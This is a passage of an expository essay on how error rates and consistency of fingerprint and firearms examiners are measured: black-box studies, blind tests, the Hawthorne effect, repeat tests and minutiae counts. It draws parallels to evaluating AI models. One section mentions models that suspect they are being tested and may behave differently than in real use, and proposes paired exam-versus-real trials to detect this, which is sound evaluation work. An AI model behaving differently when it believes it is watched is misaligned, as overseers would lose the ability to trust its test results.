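*e*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *m*).

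When skipping is unrelated to errors, *s* equals *m* and the study's measured rate equals the true rate. Khan and Carriquiry simulated a test like the FBI and Ames one, with 17.9% of answers missing. In one simulation, with *s* at 87%, the results matched the published ones, with 20 false positives and a rate of 0.7%, but the true rate was 3.6%.

An 87% chance of skipping is extreme. If examiners skipped half of the pairs they would have got wrong, the same formula turns an observed 0.7% into a true rate of about 1.2%. The FBI later released some data that do not fit the simulation. All the false positives came from examiners who had finished their assignments, and every examiner who had not finished had returned exactly half. Those examiners probably ran out of time for a second packet rather than picking out the easy pairs. Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge the mismatch, but point out that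 the release still leaves out the assigned comparisons that went unanswered, so outsiders cannot check how hard those were.

There is some evidence from the palm print study that some groups of examiners with higher error rates also left more of the test blank. Examiners employed outside the United States made half of the false positives, although they were only 18% of the active participants. They were also 29% of those who left more than half of the test blank, compared with 19% of the examiners analyzed. A gap that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Khan and Carriquiry found a similar link for examiners from unaccredited laboratories but none for two other groups with higher error rates. The evidence is weak, as they acknowledge, but it counts against the usual explanation for blank answers, that examiners were too busy. Busy examiners might also do the easy pairs first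 and leave the hard ones blank.

### Is every firearms study invalid?

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examiners and concluded that none can establish the field's scientific validity. Besides problems with volunteers, inconclusives and missing answers, they found that no study had calculated in advance how many examiners and guns it needed. None had calculated a valid confidence interval, because none had allowed for differences between guns.

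Those differences can be large even within one model of gun. In the FBI and Ames test, examiners excluded between 26% and 86% of nonmated cartridge cases, depending on which of 27 Beretta pistols the researchers used. If errors depend mainly on the gun, thousands of comparisons from 37 guns may provide little more information than a few dozen independent trials. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that a valid 95% interval for the cartridge-case false positive rate would extend to at least 18%, whereas the published interval stopped at 1.57%. The 18% is a rate that a test of 37 guns can't rule out, not an estimate of how often examiners are wrong.

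"Invalid" is a strong word for studies that found that many examiners reached the right answer on difficult items. Cuellar's own summary in Undark is more careful: "We don't know how bad this is." Alicia Carriquiry, another critic of the published rates, told Undark that firearms examination is not junk science and that high-resolution microscopy with suitable statistics gives good results. She thinks the problem is the subjective way examiners evaluate the marks. The studies support a claim about how these volunteers did on these guns, but not a single error rate for the whole profession.

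### Testing examiners without telling them

Even a perfectly scored test may mislead if people work differently when they know they are being tested. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. A laboratory can try to avoid it with a blind test, in which a test case is mixed into ordinary work.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves mainly the city's police, began giving its analysts blind tests in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality division invents a case. Staff make up a suspect with an online name generator, choose a street address from a map and take a case number from the police system. They package the evidence as an officer would and send it through the police property room. For fingerprint cases, employees leave their own prints on objects, and the local fingerprint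 database holds their prints under false names. By 2018 the laboratory had submitted 973 blind samples in six disciplines and completed 901, and analysts had recognized 51 as tests.

For firearms, Neuman and colleagues report on 51 cases that 11 examiners completed by June 2021. The examiners made no false identifications or false exclusions, but they answered "inconclusive" on 31% of the 386 mated comparisons and 74% of the 143 nonmated ones. Most of the difficulty came from bullets. Examiners excluded only 13 of 72 nonmated bullet pairs, always based on class characteristics.

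The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. With no false identifications in 143 nonmated comparisons, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is about 2%. If we count only the 37 definite conclusions, it is about 8%. The true bounds are higher because the same bullet often appears in several comparisons. Two examiners reached each conclusion jointly, so the test measured the laboratory's procedure rather than one person's skill.

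The Netherlands Forensic Institute has run a similar program. Outsiders prepared 21 tests and submitted them as real cases, and examiners could not tell 18 of them from real casework. All 50 conclusions supported the correct answer. Cuellar and colleagues regard both programs as exploratory because neither is large enough to establish an error rate.

### The dispute over the 2025 paper

Three of the 11 Houston examiners worked out which samples were fake. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (Scurich, Albright and colleagues, 2025) compared tests that examiners had recognized with tests that they had not. Examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognized a test, according to Undark's account. If they normally gave that answer on 40% of comparisons, for example, they would give it on about 57% when they recognized a test.

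Scurich calls this "direct proof" that examiners behave differently in tests. Earlier evidence was indirect. *Surveying Practicing Firearm Examiners*, by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, found that examiners reported inconclusives in about 20% of their casework, while the rate exceeds 50% in some declared tests. But the casework figure is self-reported, and researchers chose the test items to be hard. Houston's blind cases were also deliberately hard and had an inconclusive rate of 40%, so difficulty may explain much of the gap.

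The new comparison also has a weakness, because which tests the examiners recognized was not random. One examiner recognized a test because the gun smelled too old for the supposed crime. Recognizable tests may differ from the others in other respects, such as the condition of the marks, and the examiners who recognize them may be more cautious. Houston also encouraged examiners to look for tests. Anyone who spotted one got a gift card, and anyone who mistook a real case for a test had to pay the laboratory's director a dollar.

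Max Guyll, a psychologist who has run a black-box study, told Undark that several issues prevent drawing firm conclusions from the data. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said the paper had quoted his testimony without important context, and he objected to comparing tests within one laboratory with tests across many agencies. Neither would discuss the specifics on the record. The editor of the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, which published the paper, confirmed that the journal had opened an investigation into concerns about it. Undark's March 2026 report gave no outcome. Scurich said the criticisms were not substantial.

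Peter Stout, who runs the Houston laboratory and co-wrote the paper, is more cautious than Scurich. He thinks something different happens when examiners know about a test, but he notes that the program exists for quality control and that 11 people may not represent the country's roughly 900 firearms examiners. By contrast, the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror wrote that the data refute "the validity of the entire enterprise" of black-box studies to date.

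Dror's conclusion goes too far. The effect concerns how often examiners decide, and the blind cases that Neuman and colleagues reported contained no false identifications. Still, if the effect is real, examiners in declared tests call some comparisons inconclusive that they would decide in casework, and counting those answers as correct hides any errors they would have made. To learn how many errors are hidden, a laboratory would have to randomly assign comparable items to declared or blind tests, in far larger numbers than Houston has managed.

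### Refusals, failed runs and models that suspect a test

AI models also decline to answer. Suppose a heart disease model reads the records of 1,000 patients, gets 780 right and 20 wrong, and answers "cannot determine" for the other 200. Its error rate is 2% if those 200 answers count as correct, 2.5% if they are excluded, and 22% if they count as errors. If 400 of the patients have heart disease and 160 of the 200 refusals concern them, the model refuses on 40% of the sick patients and about 7% of the healthy ones. It would then be dangerous for a doctor to take "cannot determine" as a reason not to worry.

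The developer should therefore report all three answers separately for sick and healthy patients, as in the table of Chapnick's results. The developer can also rerun the refused cases and require a best guess, as Mattijssen and colleagues did with examiners. If the guesses are 95% right, the model is refusing cases it could handle. If they are no better than chance, the refusals are probably justified.

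Answers go missing when a run crashes, exceeds its time limit or produces output that the scoring program cannot read. Suppose a model completes 440 of 500 test cases and gets 396 of them right. Its accuracy is 90% if the developer drops the failed runs and 79% if they count as wrong. The longest medical records may cause the most failures and also be the hardest to diagnose, in which case 90% is too high even as a measure of diagnostic accuracy alone. The palm print study had to get its answers from busy volunteers, but a developer has a log of every assigned case and can publish it with the failures included.

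Test awareness is harder to deal with. Some models write during an evaluation that they suspect they are being tested, and how they behave then may be a poor guide to how they behave in real use. Counting these remarks misses cases where a model suspects a test but doesn't say so, just as Houston's count misses examiners who recognized a test and didn't report it.

With a model, though, a tester can run the experiment that Houston could not. The tester gives the model the same patient record twice, once as an exam question and once as an ordinary entry in a hospital's system, and repeats this for thousands of patients. If the model refuses more often or makes fewer errors on the exam version, its test results will not carry over to the hospital. The comparison works whether or not the model mentions a test, but only if the hospital version is convincing. Houston's quality division has the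 same problem with bullets and is still trying to make test bullets that look as if they had gone through a person and hit a wall.

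## Repeat tests of the same examiner and of different examiners

A repeat test compares an examiner's answer with a second answer to the same case, from the same examiner (repeatability) or a different one (reproducibility). Unlike an accuracy test, it can cover judgments that have no answer key, such as whether a smeared print holds enough detail for an identification.

### How researchers run a repeat test

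Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the 169 examiners from the 2011 fingerprint study. About seven months after the first test, each examiner received 25 pairs of prints they had already compared. Nobody told them the pairs were repeats, and they did not know how they had scored the first time. The researchers deliberately included pairs on which the examiner had made an error, including up to five false exclusions, and picked most of the rest at random. They could measure reproducibility from the first test alone, because many examiners had judged each pair in it.

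Fingerprint images are computer files, so every examiner sees exactly the same thing, but bullets have to be mailed to each examiner. In the FBI and Ames Laboratory test, examiners mailed their specimens back, and the staff cleaned off any marks, gave the sets new random numbers and sent them out again. Chumbley and colleagues labeled the specimens with barcodes, which made them hard for examiners to recognize. Examiners always received at least one other packet before getting the same one again.

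These were the same physical items, which matters because two copies of a test can differ. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a laboratory that bought two copies of one proficiency test, with bullets from the same guns. The bullets in one copy had marks good enough for definite conclusions, but those in the other did not. If two examiners had each taken a different copy and disagreed, nobody could have told whether the examiners or the bullets were responsible.

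### Fingerprint examiners

The table shows how the 72 examiners answered the second time, excluding pairs on which they made an error the first time. "No conclusion" covers both "inconclusive" and "no value".

| First answer | Second: identification | Second: no conclusion | Second: exclusion | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (mated) | 236 | 20 | 9 | 89% |
| No conclusion (mated) | 33 | 479 | 15 | 91% |
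| Exclusion (nonmated) | 0 | 44 | 426 | 91% |
| No conclusion (nonmated) | 0 | 128 | 47 | 73% |

Most changes were to or from "no conclusion", so the examiners mainly changed their minds about whether the evidence was sufficient, and seldom about which conclusion it supported. The nine exclusions in the first row are the worrying exception, because in each case an examiner who had correctly matched two prints wrongly excluded the same pair months later.

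The time between tests explains little of this inconsistency. On the retest, examiners repeated 89.7% of their judgments about whether a latent print was good enough for an identification. When the same latent happened to appear twice within the first test, typically a week apart, they repeated 92.2%.

Examiners agreed with one another somewhat less often than they agreed with themselves. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) report in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* that a second examiner reproduced 87% of identifications on mated pairs and 80% of exclusions on nonmated pairs. Much of the apparent disagreement between examiners is therefore inconsistency within each examiner. On nonmated pairs, examiners contradicted themselves about 70% as often as they contradicted one another.

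Examiners agreed less on difficult pairs, both with their own earlier decisions and with other examiners. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or medium but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. A second examiner made the same identification 85% and 55% of the time, respectively.

Examiners were less likely to repeat an error than a correct answer. Ulery and colleagues (2012) retested four false identifications, and the examiners repeated none of them. Of 226 false exclusions, they repeated 68, or 30%. The researchers estimate that a different examiner would have reproduced only 19%, because a few examiners make a disproportionate share of the false exclusions and a colleague picked at random is usually less prone to them. The 72 examiners had initially excluded 8.8% of mated pairs by mistake. If a laboratory rechecked every exclusion, about 2.7% of mated pairs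 would still be wrongly excluded if the same examiner rechecked them, and 1.7% if a colleague did so blind.

The 2011 study suggested that blind verification would also have caught its false identifications, because no two examiners made the same one. Hicklin and colleagues (2020) no longer make that claim in general, because across three studies they have now found four pairs of prints that more than one examiner falsely identified.

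### Firearms examiners

Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners*, report the repeat rounds of the FBI and Ames test. In 5,700 comparisons, 105 examiners saw their own earlier sets again, and in 5,790 comparisons, examiners received sets that someone else had already judged. These are the rates of agreement for bullets and cartridge cases together:

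| | Mated | Nonmated |
|---|---|---|
| Same examiner | 78.3% | 64.5% |
| Different examiners | 67.3% | 36.5% |

These figures look worse on the AFTE scale than they would with the usual three conclusions. The scale divides "inconclusive" into three grades (leaning toward identification, neutral, and leaning toward exclusion), and a change from one grade to another counts as a disagreement. With the three grades merged, examiners repeated their own conclusions on 83% of mated and 84% of nonmated bullet sets. Different examiners agreed with each other on 72% of mated sets and 55% of nonmated sets. Two qualified examiners comparing the same bullets from different guns therefore disagree nearly half the time, mostly because one excludes the gun and the other doesn't.

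As with fingerprints, false identifications tended not to recur. The examiners who took part in the repeat round had originally made 19 false identifications on nonmated bullets. They repeated two and changed six to exclusions.

Of the 250 volunteers who enrolled, 105 stayed long enough to be retested. Khan and Carriquiry point out in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that problems with volunteers and missing answers affect the repeat results as well as the accuracy results, because the same people produce both.

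### Agreement expected by chance

Monson and his colleagues defend these results partly by arguing that examiners agreed more often than chance would predict. In *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, Dorfman and Valliant (2022) had already rejected this argument when it appeared in an earlier report on the test.

They explain chance agreement with a flashing light. Suppose it flashes blue 10% of the time, red 50% and green 40%. An observer who can't make out the colors but knows these proportions guesses accordingly. If the same series runs twice, this observer will give the same answer both times on 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 42% of the flashes. Another observer sees 80% of the flashes clearly, guesses the rest, and gives the same answer on 88%. Cohen's kappa removes the part that guessing would produce. With *P*<sub>o</sub> as the observed agreement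 and *P*<sub>e</sub> as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>) = (0.88 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.79,

which is close to the 80% of flashes that the second observer really saw. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

For nonmated bullets, pooled over all examiners, observed agreement was 64.7% and 28.0% was expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.51. Dorfman and Valliant cite a scale from health research on which this is "weak". They would want at least 0.80 for evidence used in criminal trials, and the published graphs show that only a few examiners reached it. Nearly all examiners did better than chance, which Cohen, who devised kappa, called trivial because much more is expected of a trained judge.

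Dorfman and Valliant are right that beating chance is too low a standard, but their own standard can be unfair when most items have the same correct answer. Suppose an examiner judges 20 nonmated sets twice, each time excluding 19 and calling a different one inconclusive. The two rounds agree on 18 of the 20 sets, or 90%. But chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero even though the examiner was nearly always right. Ulery and colleagues (2012) preferred plain percentages in their main results because any correction for chance requires an assumption about how examiners guess.

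The firearms results are poor even as plain percentages. Examiners changed their answer on about one bullet comparison in six, even with the inconclusives merged. *A call for open science in forensics* agrees with Dorfman and Valliant, and also objects that the researchers withheld the raw data on individual examiners, which outsiders would need to calculate each person's kappa.

### Personal thresholds

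Hicklin and his colleagues (2020) tried to explain why fingerprint examiners disagree. They started with the first decision in a comparison, whether the latent print is good enough for an identification, and excluded the latents on which all examiners agreed. For each remaining latent, they calculated the share of examiners who called it good enough and used this to measure how much usable detail it held. They also calculated the share of latents each examiner called good enough. Some examiners accepted far more latents than others.

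Predictions of each decision based only on the majority view of the latent are wrong 19% of the time. Adding the examiner's own tendency, in a logistic regression, cuts this to 14%. The examiners behaved as if each had a personal threshold and accepted any latent whose detail exceeded it. The same method reduced the error in predicting exclusions of nonmated pairs from 20% to 15%, but it reduced the error for identifications of mated pairs only from 20% to 18%. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019), an independent reanalysis of the 2011 data, also found that examiners differed substantially in how readily they answered "inconclusive" or "no value", even after allowing for the prints each had received.

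The researchers then looked at 1,377 cases in which an examiner had judged the same latent twice. Examiners rarely changed their decisions on latents far above or below their own threshold, but often did on latents near it. They also took longer on the borderline cases and rated them as more difficult.

"Threshold" here describes a pattern in examiners' answers. Hicklin and colleagues (2020) do not suggest that examiners have an explicit rule in mind, and they doubt that examiners could put all their criteria into words. An examiner might have a low threshold because they notice more detail, tolerate more risk or are biased toward definite answers.

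Some of the disagreement also comes from forcing a continuous judgment into a few categories. In a later test with prints chosen to divide examiners, two examiners agreed exactly on 59% of conclusions on a three-step scale and gave opposite answers on 7%. On a seven-step scale that allowed answers such as "identification, but borderline", exact agreement fell to 40% and opposite answers fell to 3%. A finer scale records more disagreements but shows that many of them are small.

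### The repeat formula and the ceiling on prediction

Suppose an examiner accepts a certain latent with probability *p* each time it comes up, and the second decision does not depend on the first. The examiner accepts it twice with probability *p*² and rejects it twice with probability (1 − *p*)². The chance that the two answers differ is therefore

1 − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

At *p* = 0.9 this is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, so an examiner who gives the usual answer nine times out of ten will give two different answers in 18% of repeat tests. At *p* = 0.99 the figure is 2%, and at *p* = 0.5 it is 50%. The rate at which examiners actually changed their answers nearly matched this curve. The match is less certain for identifications and exclusions, because the researchers had much less data on them.

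The formula also implies a limit on how well a stated criterion can predict decisions. Even someone who knew everything about the examiner and the latent, including the examiner's criterion, could do no better than predict the usual answer every time. At *p* = 0.9, that prediction would be wrong 10% of the time, because the answer varies while the examiner and the latent stay the same.

For a whole set of prints, the ceiling depends on how the inconsistency is spread across them. The 72 examiners changed 10.3% of their judgments about whether a latent was good enough. If every latent had been equally uncertain, *p* would be about 0.945, and the best possible rule would predict 94.5% of the decisions. If instead about a fifth of the latents had been coin tosses and the rest certain, the rule would miss half of the coin tosses and predict 89.7%. The true ceiling lies between 89.7% and 94.5%,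 so a criterion that predicts 88% of such decisions may be almost as good as any criterion could be.

The ceiling applies to a criterion that stays the same on both occasions, such as a rule given in advance or reasons that a reader carries over from one trial to the next. Features recorded afresh each time can exceed it. If an examiner marks nine minutiae the first time and six the second, the marks may explain both answers, but the marks themselves are then not repeatable.

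### Measuring a threshold directly

Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025), in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, looked for examiners' thresholds by uncovering a print in stages. Their 56 examiners, all from different US laboratories, first compared 14 borderline mated pairs in the ordinary way. They then saw a small fragment of a latent print beside the full exemplar and had to choose identification, inconclusive or exclusion. The researchers uncovered more of the latent and asked again, through 13 stages, and repeated the procedure with a second pair. An examiner with a low threshold should choose identification at an early stage.

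The first latent was so clear that nearly every examiner identified it from a few fragments. Examiners differed more on the second, which one identified from the first fragment onward and six never identified, even when they could see all of it. Examiners who made identifications more readily in one part of the experiment tended to do so in the others, with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.45, which suggests that the tendency depends partly on the examiner.

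The examiners also filled in questionnaires. Those with a stronger "need for closure", a dislike of leaving questions open, made more identifications (*r* = 0.31), as did those under more chronic stress (*r* = 0.27). Each factor accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between examiners in the number of identifications. Belief in one's ability to cope showed no clear relationship with that number.

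These links may not hold up, and the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the spread of thresholds. Fifty-six people is a small sample for correlations of this size, and the researchers did not correct for testing several traits at once. With three traits, a common correction would require a *p*-value below 0.017, and theirs were 0.019 and 0.047. Because all the pairs were mated, every identification was correct, so an examiner who made many of them could have been skilled, incautious or both.

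### Reruns, rewordings and new versions of an AI model

A tester can repeat a case for an AI model by sending exactly the same input twice, describing the same case in other words, or giving the case to a newer version of the model. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

Few researchers have run even the simplest repeat test, which is to give a model the same input more than once. Alghamdi and Alghizzi (2026), in *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, reviewed 52 studies of language models that grade or comment on the work of second-language learners. Only five had run this test, and in those the scores varied by amounts ranging from almost nothing to two or more points on the grading scale. Fourteen of the 52 did not say which version of the model they had used, so nobody can repeat those studies.

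A model often gives consistent results when it is rerun on identical input. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam papers four times, and any two of its runs differed by an average of 0.58 points out of 40. But this consistency depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely word every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 models that scored essays and found that temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between reruns. A rerun figure for a model therefore means little unless the tester also reports the temperature, a setting that has no equivalent in tests of fingerprint examiners.

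Some models also give consistent answers when questions are reworded, which is a harder test than repeating them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave three leading models ethical dilemmas from medicine, ten times each. Answers departed from the model's usual one in 3% of identical reruns and in fewer than 9% of reworded trials, a difference that chance could explain. A rewording test needs the rerun figure as a baseline, because without it a tester would blame the wording for changes that happen anyway. The rerun figure also gives the prediction ceiling, since a reader who knew each model's usual answer to every dilemma would still be wrong about 3% of the time.

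Models that read medical images have done worse. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Rewording the questions changed between 8% and 23% of their answers but did not measurably change their accuracy, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A black-box test would therefore have missed the problem. In one example from *PSF-Med* (2026), a small medical model called MedGemma 4B answered yes when asked whether a chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax, but no when asked whether the same image gave evidence of a collapsed lung, which is the same condition.

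These reversals resemble the examiners' borderline decisions. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found that when questions about chest X-rays were reworded, a model changed its answers mainly where its probabilities were close to even. When the researchers set aside the least certain fifth of the cases, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 12.1% to 5.7%, and the error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3%.

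**A new version of a model** is more like a different examiner than the same examiner tested again. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 research papers. When both were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the older Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 92% of the papers and the newer Opus 5.5 recommended accepting 12%. Changing the instructions moved either version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, but the gap between the versions was always at least 43 points.

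A model's behavior can also change under the same version name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put the same questions to one fixed version in June and in August. By August, one measure of bias had halved, a related one had not changed, and the model had begun to refuse two of the questions. The company that hosts a model can change how much the model reasons before answering without changing the model itself. In the paper's words, "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar case in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between two tests conducted two months apart under the same name.

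### Why a model can repeat itself perfectly and still be wrong

Repeating a test reveals random error but not systematic error. Suppose a model grades essays three points too low on average, and its scores also vary at random from run to run. Averaging 100 runs will remove nearly all of the random variation, but the grade will still be three points too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that models scoring real essays were precise but had their own consistent biases. Even the best model came closer to the human scores than a second trained rater did on only one of four sets of essays.

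A model that gives consistent ratings across runs may still disagree with another model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model that rated other models' answers gave identical scores in 94% of cases across three runs at temperature zero. Its agreement with a second model was only moderate (0.627 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so at least one of the two was often consistently wrong or applying a different standard. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a model's consistency separately from its agreement with human ratings.

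A temperature of zero also hides borderline cases. Suppose a heart disease model gives "yes" a probability of 51% for one patient and 99% for another. If it answers in a single word at temperature zero, it will answer yes for both every time, and the two answers will look equally firm until someone rewords the record. The repeat formula gives no disagreement for either patient, which puts the prediction ceiling at 100%. If a stated criterion fails to predict the model's answers to these inputs, the developer cannot attribute the failure to inconsistency, whereas a laboratory sometimes could with a human examiner.

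Having a model recheck its own decisions is less useful for catching errors than having an examiner do so. When fingerprint examiners unknowingly rechecked their own false exclusions, they changed 70% of them. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input would change none of its false exclusions.

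## Studies that compare recorded features with conclusions

In a white-box study, examiners mark the features they rely on and then report a conclusion, so researchers can test whether the marks predict the conclusion. Fingerprints suit this design because examiners can mark minutiae on an image and count them.

The main white-box study is Ulery and colleagues (2014), the source of the earlier example in which nine examiners disagreed about one pair of prints. Two others came out the year before. *Understanding the sufficiency of information for fingerprint value determinations* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2013) analyzed the marks that 21 certified examiners had made on 1,850 latent prints, with no exemplar to compare. *Improving the Understanding and the Reliability of the Concept of "Sufficiency"* (Neumann, Champod and colleagues, 2013) reports the National Institute of Justice study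 mentioned earlier, in which 146 examiners and trainees compared up to 15 pairs each. All three studies found that the number of minutiae an examiner marks is a good guide to that examiner's own decision, though it is a much poorer guide to a colleague's.

### How the 2014 study worked

The researchers recruited 170 practicing examiners and gave each of them 22 pairs of prints. The software first showed the latent print alone. The examiner painted it in six colors to show how clear each area was, marked its features and judged whether it had any value. If the examiner judged that it did, the software added the exemplar. The examiner then marked which features corresponded in the two prints, flagged doubtful correspondences and differences, reported a conclusion and rated the difficulty. Examiners could revise their marks on the latent after seeing the exemplar, but the software recorded the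 changes.

The instructions covered minutiae, cores and deltas (landmarks in the overall ridge pattern), and finer details such as pores and ridge edges, which examiners call level-3 detail. Some examiners never marked a core or a delta, and most never marked any level-3 detail, so the study is a much better test of minutiae than of the finer details.

The 320 pairs (231 mated and 89 nonmated) covered different combinations of four properties: the number of corresponding minutiae, the clarity of the prints, the presence of a core or delta, and complexity, such as distortion or a confusing background. In casework these properties tend to go together, because examiners can see more minutiae in a clear print. The researchers varied them independently to find out the effect of each. They also favored pairs with few minutiae, near the border between "identification" and "inconclusive". Each examiner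 received 17 mated and five nonmated pairs, without being told the proportions.

### Predicting an examiner's own conclusion

The researchers used logistic regression, which turns a count into a probability. Suppose an examiner marks *C* corresponding minutiae on a mated pair, and π is the probability that this examiner makes an identification. The model is

ln(π / (1 − π)) = *a* + *bC*,

where *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data. In the fitted model, π is about 50% at seven minutiae and 90% at ten, so each additional minutia roughly doubles the odds of an identification. To score the model, the researchers treated any probability above 50% as a prediction of "identification". In practice, the model predicted an identification whenever the examiner had marked eight or more corresponding minutiae.

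This rule mispredicted 6.0% of 2,671 decisions. In 2.4% of decisions, the examiner made an identification with seven or fewer minutiae, and in 3.6%, the examiner marked eight or more but did not make an identification. Always guessing "identification", the most common answer, would have been wrong 38.1% of the time.

The table compares the count with other predictors and shows how well one examiner's record predicts another examiner's decision on the same pair. Each figure is the percentage of decisions that a rule mispredicted.

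| Basis for the prediction | Same examiner | Another examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "identification" | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| Difficulty rating | 24.1% | 26.3% |
| Clarity | 17.1% | 23.7% |
| First examiner's conclusion | – | 20.5% |
| Count of corresponding minutiae | 6.0% | 20.4% |
| Count and clarity | 5.8% | 20.9% |

The 6.0% measures only how well the count separates identifications from answers of "inconclusive" or "no value" when the prints share a source. The researchers left out all nonmated pairs and the 125 mated pairs that examiners wrongly excluded, because exclusions depend on differences between the prints.

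Much of the improvement on 38.1% was also easy to achieve. Examiners who judged a latent print to have no value never saw the exemplar, so they could not mark corresponding minutiae. Examiners also marked none in 42% of their inconclusive answers on mated pairs. As a result, a rule based only on whether the examiner marked any corresponding minutiae is wrong just 12.6% of the time. Using the number of minutiae lowers this to 6.0%. Tests of AI explanations also need simple baselines like this one, because a high score may come mostly from the easy cases.

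### The tipping point at about seven minutiae

At every count above seven corresponding minutiae, most of the answers on mated pairs were identifications. Only 16 identifications, or 1%, had fewer than seven. Most of those examiners had relied on other features or doubtful correspondences, or had marked the features in both prints without linking them. But some examiners answered "inconclusive" after marking as many as 20 corresponding minutiae, mostly on prints with gaps or unclear detail.

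The tipping point describes the group, and individual examiners seemed to differ widely. More than a third made at least one identification with eight or fewer minutiae, while for others the lowest count was as high as 14. But the researchers found through simulations that most of this spread came from the small number of pairs each examiner saw. An examiner who sees only 17 mated pairs may never get one just above their threshold.

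The remaining differences mostly reflected how many minutiae each examiner tended to mark. Examiners with a high minimum marked more minutiae on the same prints and were no less likely to make an identification. An examiner who says they need ten minutiae may therefore be no stricter than one who says they need seven.

The 2013 study of latent prints found no sharp cutoff either. Its examiners judged whether each latent was good enough for an identification. A cutoff of 12 minutiae would have correctly predicted 84% of the "good enough" judgments, but also wrongly predicted that judgment for 12% of the other latents. Examiners accepted some latents with very few minutiae and rejected others with more than 20.

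These exceptions were often mistakes. A panel of three examiners reviewed 98 latents on which the marks seemed inconsistent with the judgment. Although asked to give the original examiner the benefit of the doubt, the panel found the marks or the judgment incorrect on 66 latents and debatable on another 18. A laboratory could use such mismatches to choose cases for review. However, the panel saw only mismatched cases, so we do not know how often it would have objected to ordinary ones.

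### Why clarity added so little

According to the profession's own guideline, clarity should matter as well as the number of minutiae. The Scientific Working Group on Friction Ridge Analysis, Study and Technology (SWGFAST), which wrote standards for fingerprint examiners, had published a graph in which the clearer the prints are, the fewer minutiae an examiner needs.

If examiners worked this way, a model that used both clarity and the count should have predicted their conclusions noticeably better than one that used the count alone. But adding clarity reduced the error only from 6.0% to 5.8%. The 2013 study had also found that clarity added little, but its clear latents usually had many minutiae, which made the two effects hard to separate. The 2014 study varied clarity and the count independently and still found that clarity had almost no additional effect.

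Ulery and colleagues (2014) suggest that clarity affects which minutiae an examiner marks. Suppose a smeared print has 12 minutiae, but the examiner trusts only six enough to mark them. The count of six already reflects the smearing, so a separate measure of clarity adds little. An examiner who testifies that clarity influenced the conclusion could be right, even though clarity barely improves the model.

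The measure of clarity was also imperfect. Most participants had never painted a clarity map before. The researchers could calculate the clarity of the matching area only when an examiner had marked at least three corresponding features, so the measure partly reflects whether the examiner had found a match at all. A rule based only on whether there were three corresponding minutiae was wrong 13.6% of the time, compared with 17.1% for clarity.

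Neumann and colleagues found a larger role for features other than the count. They trained a random forest to predict whether an examiner would answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". A random forest combines many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the cases and tested on the rest. Its predictions were wrong 19% of the time. Always guessing "inconclusive", the most common answer, would have been wrong 58% of the time.

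The number of paired minutiae was again the best predictor, but predictions based on it alone had an error of about 34%. Adding a measure of how rarely the minutiae occur in that arrangement cut the error to 28%. Other variables, including the quality of the minutiae and any differences the examiner had noted, accounted for the rest of the improvement. Experience, certification and level-3 detail mattered little.

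The 19% is not directly comparable with the 6.0% from the 2014 study. Neumann's group chose all 15 pairs to produce disagreement among examiners, and their model also had to predict exclusions. It missed 28% of those, mainly because examiners documented them inconsistently. Some marked the differences between the prints, some marked the similarities, and some marked nothing. A low count also fits both "exclusion" and "inconclusive", which may be why the count alone predicted conclusions less well.

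### Predicting another examiner's conclusion

Predictions of a second examiner's decision based on the first examiner's count of corresponding minutiae were wrong 20.4% of the time. The first examiner had to mark 17 corresponding minutiae for a 90% chance that the second would make an identification, compared with ten for a 90% chance that the first would make one. Each additional minutia the first examiner marked raised the second examiner's odds of making an identification by only about a quarter.

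The first examiner's conclusion alone predicted the second examiner's decision almost as well, with an error of 20.5%. Adding the count reduced the error only to 20.0%. Once we know that an examiner made an identification, the count therefore tells us very little more about whether a colleague would agree.

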